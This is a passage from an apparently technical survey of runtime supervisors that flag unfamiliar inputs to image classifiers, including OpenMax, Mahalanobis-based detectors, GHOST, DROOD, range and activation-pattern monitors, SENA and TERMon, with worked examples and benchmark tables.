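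In the toy network, the teapot has logits of 8 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. If $\alpha$ is 3 and the Weibull curves give the teapot an outlier probability of 0.9 for cat and 1 for dog, the cat logit drops to 3.2, the dog logit drops to 1.3, and "unknown" gets a logit of 5.5. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.89, so OpenMax rejects the teapot, although its ordinary MSP was 0.997.

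Bendale and Boult say that their vectors come from the penultimate layer, but *MetaMax* (2022) describes them as the outputs of the layer immediately before softmax, which are the logits. The kite has exactly the same logits as the typical cat, so its distance is zero and the method still accepts it.

OpenMax uses one threshold for all classes and compares an input with the classes that have the highest logits. The class whose average activation is nearest to the input may not be among them. OpenMax often fails to reject an input from an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, as Bendale and Boult found with unfamiliar images that were fine-grained variants of ImageNet classes.

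OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get confident predictions. It handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. The proposed search for settings uses a sample of unfamiliar images as well as training images. Using more distances in the Weibull fit made OpenMax reject more unfamiliar images but also more familiar ones.

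Relying on the 20 most extreme examples is risky if some are mislabeled. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Boult co-wrote, reports that methods of this type were sensitive to such examples and took a lot of resources to tune.

### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee and colleagues, models each class as a Gaussian cloud of activations. As in the liver system of Graf and colleagues, each class has its own mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together:

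$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (h_i - \mu_k)(h_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$s(h) = \min_k\, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

For uncorrelated features, each term of this minimum is the squared standardised distance from before, with the shared deviations. Correlations can change it a lot. With two features that lie $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations from the mean and have a correlation of $\rho$, the squared distance is

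$$\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

If two features have a correlation of 0.8, an input two standard deviations above the mean on both has a squared distance of only 4.4, because the features usually rise together. An input two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below on the other has a squared distance of 40. A supervisor that ignores the correlation computes a squared distance of 8 for both inputs.

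Lee and colleagues apply this to several layers. At each layer, their algorithm finds the nearest class, changes the input slightly to bring it closer to that class, and measures the distance again. It then combines the layers using weights from a logistic regression, which must be fitted on examples of both familiar and abnormal inputs. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), researchers have since switched to using only the penultimate layer, usually with one threshold for all classes.

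### What a shared covariance assumes

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the shared covariance to linear discriminant analysis, an older method of classification. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, and class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the inputs, the probability of class $k$ is

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \quad b_k = \ln \pi_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k$$

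This has the same form as a network's last layer followed by softmax. The squared distance also contains the term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, which is the same for every class and so cancels out of the probabilities. Because the distance includes this term, it can be large for an input that is far from every class even when softmax is confident.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax probabilities, but the converse is not true, because a network with a softmax output can have activations of almost any shape. The survey notes that assigning each input to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as softmax or better, and takes this as evidence for the assumptions. This is only weak evidence for using them in a supervisor, because accurate classification mainly requires that the class means are far apart, while rejection depends on how the most unusual members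 of each class are distributed.

Sharing a covariance also brings back the problem that class-specific thresholds are meant to solve. In the two-feature example, if class A has standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, class B has 2 and 1, and both are equally common, the shared variances are the averages of the class variances, 2.5 and 0.625. The input 2 and 1 units from its class mean then gets a score of 4/2.5 + 1/0.625 = 3.2 in either class. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that the predicted class is also the nearest.

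| | Own deviations, limit 5.99 | Shared covariance, limit 5.99 | Shared covariance, limits 2.4 (A) and 9.6 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections in A | 5% | 0.06% | 5% |
| False rejections in B | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| The input, if labelled A | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| The input, if labelled B | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A single limit makes the supervisor far too lenient with A and too strict with B. Separate limits fully correct this only because B is exactly twice as spread out as A in every direction. If A varied mostly along the first feature and B mostly along the second, one limit per class couldn't correct for the difference in shape.

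Müller and Hein measured how badly real networks violate the assumption. They compared each ImageNet class's variance with the shared variance over all directions and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, two modern image networks, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about half. For a vision transformer (ViT) trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation, the average was only 0.05.

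Detection quality followed the same order. The test used NINCO, a set of photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet objects, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. The Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of the NINCO photographs with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with the ViT, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

### A separate covariance for each class

Estimating a separate covariance for every class takes a lot of data. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that if a class has fewer examples than there are features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions. Computing the distance would then require dividing by zero. Sharing one covariance avoids this by pooling the examples of all classes.

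One network that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested has 1,280 penultimate units, so a single covariance matrix contains about 820,000 different numbers, but ImageNet has at most about 1,600 training photographs per class. Even when there are slightly more examples than features, the smallest variances are estimated as much too low, which gives ordinary inputs very large distances. The problem is worst for rare classes. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps them, but the matrix weights each class by its number of examples, so it mainly describes how the common classes vary.

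Separate covariances can also make a nearest-class method choose the less likely class. Suppose an input is 1 unit from the means of both A and B along one axis and 0.5 units along the other. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 from A and 0.5 from B, so B is nearer. But the density of A at that point is almost twice as high, because B is spread over a larger area. The 2019 paper therefore says that such a method needs the full log-likelihood, which adds a term for the size of each class's spread. A supervisor that uses only the predicted class can omit this term, because it is constant for each class and can be included in that class's threshold.

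Johnsen and Remonato use the predicted class. They model the pre-activations, the weighted sums that each unit computes before applying its activation function. In many networks, that function replaces negative numbers with zero, which produces so many zeros that a Gaussian curve cannot fit the results. Their classifier had only two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, so they could estimate a covariance for each class, but they warn that the estimates may be inaccurate for small classes.

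The method converts an input's Mahalanobis distance from a class mean to a p-value, which is the expected share of correctly classified inputs of that class that lie at least as far from the mean. The supervisor rejects the prediction if the p-value is below a chosen significance level. This level is the same for all classes, but if the p-values come from each class's own recorded distances, it corresponds to a different distance in each class, so the distance thresholds are in effect class-specific.

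The p-value can be computed from the chi-squared distribution, which is correct if the pre-activations are Gaussian, or from the recorded distances, which requires no such assumption. In a test on handwritten digits, with a level of 5% and only the penultimate layer, the method based on recorded distances rejected about 5% of correct predictions, while the chi-squared method rejected 23%. Reducing this to 5% required a level of about 2 in 100 billion. The Gaussian model fit poorly even though recognizing handwritten digits is one of the easiest tasks in image classification.

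If the supervisor monitors several layers, it gets a p-value for each and has to combine them. Johnsen and Remonato tried Fisher's method and the Cauchy method. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent, but layers are not independent, because the network computes each one from the one before. The Cauchy method tolerates dependence better.

### GHOST and one Gaussian per feature

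GHOST avoids the large covariance matrices by ignoring correlations. It stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature in each class, computed from the correctly classified training examples. For a new input, it adds up the absolute standardised deviations from the predicted class:

$$s = \sum_d \frac{|h_d - \mu_{\hat{y},d}|}{\sigma_{\hat{y},d}}$$

It then divides the logit of the predicted class by $s$ and rejects the input if the result is too low. The reciprocal, $s / \ell_{\hat{y}}$, is an anomaly score that is higher for less familiar inputs. In the two-feature example, standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 give $s = 4$, while standard deviations of 2 and 1 give $s = 2$. If the logit is 10 in both cases, the anomaly scores are 0.4 and 0.2.

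GHOST uses one threshold for all classes, but the statistics make only part of the score comparable across classes. If the features are Gaussian, the expected value of $s$ is the same for every class, about 0.8 times the number of features. But GHOST doesn't rescale the logits, so a difficult class with generally lower logits will still have more false rejections.

The sum treats each feature as separate evidence. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, an input two standard deviations above the mean on both gets the same sum as an input two above on one and two below on the other, although the latter is far more unusual. If a hundred features mostly duplicate each other, one ordinary deviation counts a hundred times. Rabinowitz and colleagues mention a version with full covariances but leave it to future work.

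They tested GHOST on four ImageNet networks against several sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows results for NINCO and OpenImage-O, a set drawn from a public image database. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The last three columns show how unevenly the supervisor performs across classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the unfamiliar images passed, and measured the share of each class's images that the network classified correctly and the supervisor accepted. Each value is the standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean, so a lower value means the shares are more even.

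| Network | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, GHOST | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, largest logit | Unevenness, GHOST | Unevenness, MSP | Unevenness, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-H | NINCO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| MAE-H | OpenImage-O | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | NINCO | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | OpenImage-O | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
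| Swin-T | NINCO | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Swin-T | OpenImage-O | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | NINCO | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | OpenImage-O | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

GHOST does best in every row, but by much less on the two weaker networks, Swin-T and DenseNet-121. A second measure is the share of NINCO images a supervisor has to let through to keep 95% of the network's normal accuracy. On MAE-H, this was 35% with GHOST and 51% with MSP, but on DenseNet-121 GHOST was slightly worse, at 55% compared with 53%. GHOST also did worse than the distance from the nearest training examples on one set of unfamiliar ImageNet classes, and about the same as MSP on two sets of scenes, which seem to contain some ImageNet objects.

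With 50 test images per class, chance would add only about 0.07 to the unevenness figure for a class with an accepted share of 80%, so noise doesn't explain the differences. However, a better detector can use a looser threshold and still reject 90% of the unfamiliar images. It then accepts more familiar images in every class, which alone tends to lower the unevenness figure.

One result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. For DenseNet-121 and a set of unfamiliar classes chosen to be easy, GHOST had a slightly lower AUROC than the largest logit (0.77 against 0.79) but also lower unevenness (0.38 against 0.51). The paper doesn't compare GHOST with the same score computed from one set of statistics for all classes, which would show directly how much the class statistics contribute.

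### Are the activations Gaussian?

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a standard normality test on every feature in every class, which took 1.28 million tests for MAE-H. The test rejected normality in 2.8% of cases for MAE-H, 3.1% for ConvNeXtV2-H, 0.6% for Swin-T and 8.3% for DenseNet-121. They say that rates around 3% are expected at 95% confidence, and recommend running the test before using GHOST on a new network.

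That reading seems too generous. The tests used Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter so that the chance of even one false alarm among all of them is at most 5%. If the correction covered all the tests, Gaussian features should usually have produced no rejections, but MAE-H produced about 36,000. The features that passed aren't necessarily Gaussian either, because the correction makes mild departures very hard to detect. Testing one feature at a time also gives no information about correlations between features.

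Müller and Hein instead checked the lengths of activation vectors. If a class is Gaussian with many features, these lengths should be nearly constant, because the features' random variations mostly average out. On SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 penultimate units, the lengths varied far more than in simulated Gaussian data with the same means and shared covariance. The centred activations also had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

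This may be compatible with the low rejection rates for GHOST's networks. Müller and Hein pooled the centred activations of all classes, and a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads has heavy tails even if each class is Gaussian. So some of the heavy tails they observed may come from the shared covariance. In that case, class-specific statistics would help more than a different distribution.

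On SwinV2-B, inputs with long activation vectors got large Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, and unfamiliar inputs with short vectors went undetected. This also explains why the detector often misses plain black or single-colour images, which produce little activity in the network. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ divides every activation vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This lowered the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks.

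Normalising discards the overall size of the activations. An input with activations of 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 1 would look identical to the typical cat from the toy network, whose activations are twice as large. GHOST relies partly on such differences, since Rabinowitz and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to produce activations of unusual size. Müller and Hein found that not all networks give unfamiliar inputs shorter vectors, so whether using the length helps or harms has to be checked for each network.

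### DROOD and densities at every layer

Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy (2025), in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the Gaussian assumption. Their method, DROOD, estimates the shape of each distribution from the data and uses every layer. It first reduces each channel $j$ to its largest activation $t_j$. For each class $c$, it then computes how extreme that value is among the class's training images:

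$$q_{c,j} = \min\big(F_{c,j}(t_j),\ 1 - F_{c,j}(t_j)\big)$$

Here $F_{c,j}(t)$ is the share of those images with a value of at most $t$. A $q$ close to zero means that the activation is unusually low or high for the class. DROOD next estimates the density $f_{c,j}$ of the $q$ values by placing a small Gaussian bump on each training value and adding up the bumps, and combines the channels of a layer by adding the logarithms:

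$$v_c = \sum_j \ln f_{c,j}(q_{c,j})$$

With ten classes, each layer gives a list of ten numbers, however many channels it has. DROOD measures the average distance from this list to the lists of the five nearest training images, then uses separate validation images to convert this average to a p-value. It multiplies the p-values of all layers and rejects the input if the product is below a threshold.

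DROOD's densities are class-specific, but it uses the same threshold for all classes. It doesn't use the predicted class, so it can detect unusual images but not a disagreement between the activations and the predicted class.

DROOD also assumes that channels are independent and that layers are independent. If two channels always rise and fall together, DROOD counts their evidence twice, as GHOST does. Multiplying the layers' p-values ranks inputs in the same order as Fisher's method and has the same problem when layers are dependent. This dependence doesn't distort the overall false rejection rate, because Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of validation images. But it can give too much weight to evidence that several layers repeat.

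DROOD was tested on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, SVHN, LSUN (a set of scenes) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The table shows the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when 95% of familiar images are accepted. MaSF is an earlier method that also combines statistical tests over all layers.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | ODIN (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | MaSF (%) | DROOD (%) |
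|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| ResNet34 | Average of all four | 31.7 | 13.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| DenseNet-BC | CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 42.8 | 25.6 |
| DenseNet-BC | Average of all four | 31.3 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 16.9 | – | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT | Average of all four | 10.0 | – | 0.5 | 0.01 |

DROOD has the lowest average miss rate on every network. Its gain over MaSF comes mainly from CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble CIFAR-10. MaSF did better on TinyImageNet with ResNet34, where it missed 0.35% and DROOD missed 1.12%. The Mahalanobis detector has no results for the ViT because the published code needed too much memory.

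Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They chose five neighbours because that number gave the best results, but they didn't say which data they used to choose it. They also didn't test a version without class-specific densities, so the gain could come from using all the layers, from the nearest-neighbour step or from the class statistics.

Henriksson and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet overlap, so a supervisor shouldn't be able to separate them completely. But with the ViT, DROOD missed 0.00% of the TinyImageNet images. It apparently rejected even those that show a CIFAR-10 class, perhaps because it picked up differences in how the two sets were photographed or resized. These rejections count as successes in the test, but in use they would be false alarms whenever the network had named the object correctly.

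## How do methods check activations against ranges and firing patterns recorded for each class?

A supervisor can store the lowest and highest activation of every unit on the training images of each class, or just which units were active. It then rejects a prediction when the new input's activations don't fit the record for the predicted class. These checks are fast and don't assume any particular distribution. But networks have many units, and an ordinary input often has an unusual activation in at least one of them.

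### A range for every unit

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and sort their activations in one or more late layers by class. Within each class, they group similar activations into clusters. For each cluster, they store the minimum and maximum of every unit, which define a box with one dimension per unit. At run time, the supervisor accepts a prediction if the new activations lie inside at least one box of the predicted class. If it monitors several layers, all of them have to accept.

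Suppose the toy network's training set contains three cats, with activations (5, 5, 4, 2), (7, 6, 5, 3) and (3, 4, 2, 0). The ranges for "cat" are then 3 to 7, 4 to 6, 2 to 5 and 0 to 3. The kite, at (10, 0, 4, 2), falls outside the first two ranges, so the supervisor rejects it. The teapot, at (4, 4, 2, 0), lies inside every range and passes.

This method has no separate anomaly score or threshold. The ends of the ranges are the limits, and every class has its own.

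The supervisor always accepts the training images that went into its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues add that once further familiar images no longer enlarge the boxes, every rejection is justified, because the input can't belong to the predicted class. But nobody can confirm that the boxes have reached that point, since the next image may always set a new maximum. The group simulated that point by adding the test images to the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false rejections, because the group then tested the supervisor on those same images. Detection of unknown classes often barely changed.

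### Which units are on?

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep even less information. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so each unit is either on (above zero) or off. The supervisor records these states as a string of ones and zeros and stores every string that the correctly classified training images of a class produced. For a new input, it counts the units that differ from the nearest stored string of the predicted class (the Hamming distance) and warns if the count exceeds a limit.

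The three toy cats give the patterns 1111, 1111 and 1110. The kite's pattern, 1011, differs from 1111 in one unit, so the supervisor rejects the kite only if the limit is zero. A typical truck, at (1, 1, 2, 10), also has the pattern 1111. If the network labels that truck "cat", the pattern check does not detect the error, but the range check does, because the truck's first unit is well below 3.

Cheng and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits and a monitor for stop signs in a network that classifies German traffic signs. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, which are consistent with totals of 10,000 digits and about 240 traffic signs.

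| Test | Distance allowed | Warnings | Warnings about wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 | 8 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 |

Allowing a larger distance makes each warning more reliable, but it also makes the supervisor miss most errors on the digits. The network misclassified 119 digits, and the supervisor caught 69% of them at distance 0 but only 16% at distance 2. The stop sign results look better, since increasing the distance from 0 to 3 removed 66 false warnings and only two correct ones. But the main figure, that 54.5% of warnings concern real errors, is based on only eleven images, six of which were real errors.

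Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine, meaning that the pattern really is new, and in their view this makes such a monitor easier to certify for safety. But at distance 0, the network classified 89% of the digits with new patterns correctly.

Later versions record more than whether each unit is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses several bits per unit to store which interval the activation falls in. Two bits give four intervals, and with suitable boundaries the method becomes a range monitor. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), the drawback is that the Hamming distance loses its simple meaning, because one changed bit no longer corresponds to one unit switching on or off.

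The same tutorial describes a method by Olber and colleagues that extends on/off patterns to convolutional layers, whose units form channels. The method reduces each channel to a single value and counts the channel as on if that value exceeds a chosen percentile, rather than zero. It also stores the patterns as plain arrays, so a graphics processor can compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

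### Relations between units

A box treats each unit separately, so it includes combinations that never occurred in training. In the three toy cats, the first two units rise and fall together and never differ by more than 1. An input with activations of 7 and 4 in those units is inside both ranges, even though the values differ by 3.

Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which add limits on relations between pairs of units and would catch this input. On handwritten digits, octagons in one layer detected fewer unknown digits and raised more false warnings than boxes in four layers, and they took 121 seconds instead of 2. The comparison favours boxes because they used three more layers.

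Gram matrices capture another kind of relation. Let $F_i(p)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in the image. The Gram matrix contains one number for each pair of channels:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Suppose an image of a cat produces activations of 4 and 0 at two positions in both channel 1 and channel 2. Then $G_{12} = 4 \cdot 4 + 0 \cdot 0 = 16$. If an unfamiliar image produces 4 and 0 in channel 1 but 0 and 4 in channel 2, each channel still has the same maximum, so a range monitor that stores channel maxima detects no difference. But $G_{12}$ drops to zero because the two channels are no longer active at the same position.

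Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, set bounds on the entries of Gram matrices and add up the deviations from those bounds. Their results suggest that the relations between channels contribute little on easy tests. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, minimum and maximum bounds on the complete matrices detected 99.3% of the images in iSUN, a set of scenes, while bounds on only the diagonal entries, which describe each channel separately, detected 99.1%. A harder test might show a larger difference, since these scores left hardly any room for improvement. With bounds based on the mean and variance instead, the complete matrices detected 97.1%.

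### Why ordinary inputs fall outside the ranges

Suppose a supervisor monitors 100 independent units, and each one leaves its range for 1% of familiar inputs. Assume also that the network classifies these inputs correctly. If a single violation is enough for rejection, the false rejection rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634$$

Suppose a supervisor rejects a prediction when any of 100 units leaves its recorded range. If each unit independently does so on 1% of the predictions the supervisor should accept, the supervisor rejects 63% of those predictions. Real units are correlated, which usually lowers this rate. If all 100 units left their ranges together, the rate would be 1%.

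More training data also reduces false rejections, but slowly. If a class has $n$ training images, a unit's value for a new familiar image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ values. The chance that it falls outside the recorded range, as a new maximum or minimum, is therefore $2/(n+1)$. This is 1% with 199 training images and about 0.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, a supervisor that monitors 1,000 independent units would still reject about 86% of familiar inputs.

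Minimum and maximum ranges are strictest for the classes with the fewest examples. A unit's activation falls outside its range about ten times as often for a class with 100 training images as for a class with 1,000. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. They used coarser clusters for these classes and made every box 10% larger.

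The obvious remedy is to widen the ranges. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes adding a fixed margin at both ends. It also describes a method by Hashemi and colleagues that sets each range to the mean plus or minus a certain number of standard deviations and allows a few violations. A supervisor can also add up how far the activations lie outside their ranges.

The table compares these options for 100 independent, normally distributed units. Each unit's range extends 2.58 standard deviations on either side of its mean, which gives the 1% violation rate. The last three rules all have a false rejection rate of 1.8%. In one kind of unfamiliar input, every unit varies 31% more than usual. In the other, one unit is six standard deviations from its mean and the rest vary as usual.

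| Rule | False rejections | Detected, all units vary more | Detected, one extreme unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, range ±2.58 | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Any violation, range ±3.74 | 1.8% | 36% | 100% |
| More than three violations, range ±2.58 | 1.8% | 74% | 8% |
| Total excess above about 1.6, range ±2.58 | 1.8% | about 70% | 100% |

Wider ranges still catch a single extreme unit but miss many small deviations. Counting violations catches many small deviations but misses a single extreme unit, because each violation counts the same however far the unit is out of range. The total excess handles both cases reasonably well in this example. Unlike the summed deviations in GHOST, it excludes units inside their ranges.

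Using several boxes per class improves detection by excluding the empty space that one large box would contain. However, each box is then built from fewer images and has narrower ranges, so ordinary inputs will violate those ranges more often unless the supervisor also widens the boxes or tolerates some violations.

### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines several boxes per class with a graded score. Its supervisor monitors the penultimate layer and one or more convolutional layers. For each convolutional channel, it records the channel's lowest value, its highest value and the share of positions where it is active. It then divides the vector of penultimate activations, and each convolutional layer's vectors of lowest and highest values, by their respective lengths.

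A class with $n$ training images gets about $\sqrt{n}$ boxes. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so it gets about 22 boxes of about 23 images each. By the formula above, a new image from a familiar class would violate about 8% of the ranges in a random group of that size. The clusters aren't random, but they are small enough that a rule that rejects an image for any violation would reject almost everything.

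The score is therefore the number of violations in the box that fits best. If $\mathcal{B}_{\hat{y}}$ is the set of boxes for the predicted class, and $l_{B,j}$ and $u_{B,j}$ are the bounds of box $B$ on the monitored value $\phi_j$, the score is

$$s = \min_{B \in \mathcal{B}_{\hat{y}}} \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\phi_j < l_{B,j} \ \text{or}\ \phi_j > u_{B,j}\big]$$

Another version adds up the distances by which the values exceed their bounds. The paper describes it as typically slightly stronger, but for convolutional networks it has the higher AUROC in only three of eight comparisons. One possible reason is that the sum gives too much weight to the share of active positions, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, while the entries of a unit vector with hundreds of components are mostly small.

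Both versions depend on the network's label being a sensible class to check against. Another version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. Suppose an input violates 20 bounds for "cat" and 200 for "dog". If the network gives cat a probability of 99% and dog 1%, the average is about 22. At 60% and 40%, it is 92. This score therefore also rises when the network is uncertain, and any gain over MSP may come partly from combining the boxes with information that MSP already uses.

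Yahiaoui and colleagues evaluated the method on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests. "Near" images resemble the training set, such as other photographs of objects, and "far" images differ more, such as textures or house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet networks. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Violations, predicted class | Violations, all classes weighted |
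|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.694 | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.747 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
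| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

Checking only the predicted class works well on far images, but on near images it does worse than plain MSP for every training set except CIFAR-10. Weighting all classes removes most of that gap. SCALE, a method that rescales activations before computing the output, still did better on ImageNet, with 0.965 on far images and 0.814 on near ones. With two transformer networks trained on ImageNet, the weighted violation count did best on near images, at 0.823 and 0.830, compared with 0.801 and 0.790 for the best competing methods.

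The choice of layers involves a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three convolutional layers to the penultimate layer raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 on far images but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.771 on near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near images share the fine visual detail of familiar ones, so bounds on early layers add mostly noise. The best layers therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, and a designer who doesn't know which kind to expect can't choose them in advance.

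### Using wrong predictions to set the limits

The methods above learn only from correct predictions, but a network's training errors may show where its predictions become unreliable. The tutorial describes a method by Yan and colleagues that uses activations before negative values become zero. For each class, the method selects units that are always positive or always negative. It then sets an upper or lower bound for each unit to exclude values from wrong predictions, and counts the units that violate their bounds.

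For example, a unit's activation might lie between 2 and 9 for correctly classified cats and between 0.5 and 3 for wrong predictions. A lower bound of 3 excludes the wrong predictions, but also every correctly classified cat with an activation between 2 and 3. Allowing several violations before rejecting a prediction makes one such unit less likely to cause a false rejection.

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) uses training errors to set one distance threshold per class. For "cat", it separates the training images of cats that the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. *SENA* keeps 10% as representatives, choosing correctly classified images from the regions where these are densest, which removes outliers and saves memory.

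Next, the method computes the distances between pairs of representatives and the distances from the representatives to the misclassified cats. The two sets of distances usually overlap. The threshold is the mean of all distances in the overlap plus their standard deviation.

Suppose the distances between representatives are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and those to misclassified cats are 3, 5, 7 and 10. The overlap runs from the smallest distance to a misclassified cat, 3, to the largest distance between representatives, 8. The distances strictly between 3 and 8 are 4, 5, 6, 5 and 7. Their mean is 5.4 and their standard deviation is 1.0, and the threshold is the sum, 6.4. At run time, the supervisor rejects a "cat" prediction if the input's average distance to the representatives exceeds 6.4.

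However, the threshold reflects the wrong kind of error. It depends on cats that the network called something else, but the supervisor applies it to inputs that the network calls "cat". Among those inputs, the errors to detect are dogs or trucks labelled "cat". The threshold doesn't take these errors into account, although the same training run would have provided them.

Ferreira and colleagues compared how well SENA, the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, and three output scores reject wrong predictions on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table averages their results for each type of input, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance. The familiar data were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, plus handwritten digits in the tests on new classes only.

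| Inputs | Experiments | SENA | Boxes | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones | 16 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial images | 6 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SENA and the boxes did equally well on new classes, so the extra information from training errors brought no overall gain there. On altered images, both rejected many correct predictions.

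The comparison with the output scores is less fair. Ferreira and colleagues chose the thresholds for MSP and energy on the training images, where the network makes few mistakes and tends to be overconfident. They correctly argue that designers can't tune a supervisor on unfamiliar inputs in advance, but held-out familiar images would have given better thresholds without requiring any unfamiliar ones. The output scores missed many wrong predictions, as expected with thresholds that were too lenient.

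### TERMon, a range monitor in hardware

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) is a range monitor for small devices such as remote sensors, where a fault can corrupt the network's stored weights without causing any visible error. It checks only eight numbers. Two describe the input image (its mean and standard deviation), three describe activations inside the network, and three describe the output probabilities. Each number has a range for each class, and TERMon flags a prediction if any number falls outside its range for the predicted class.

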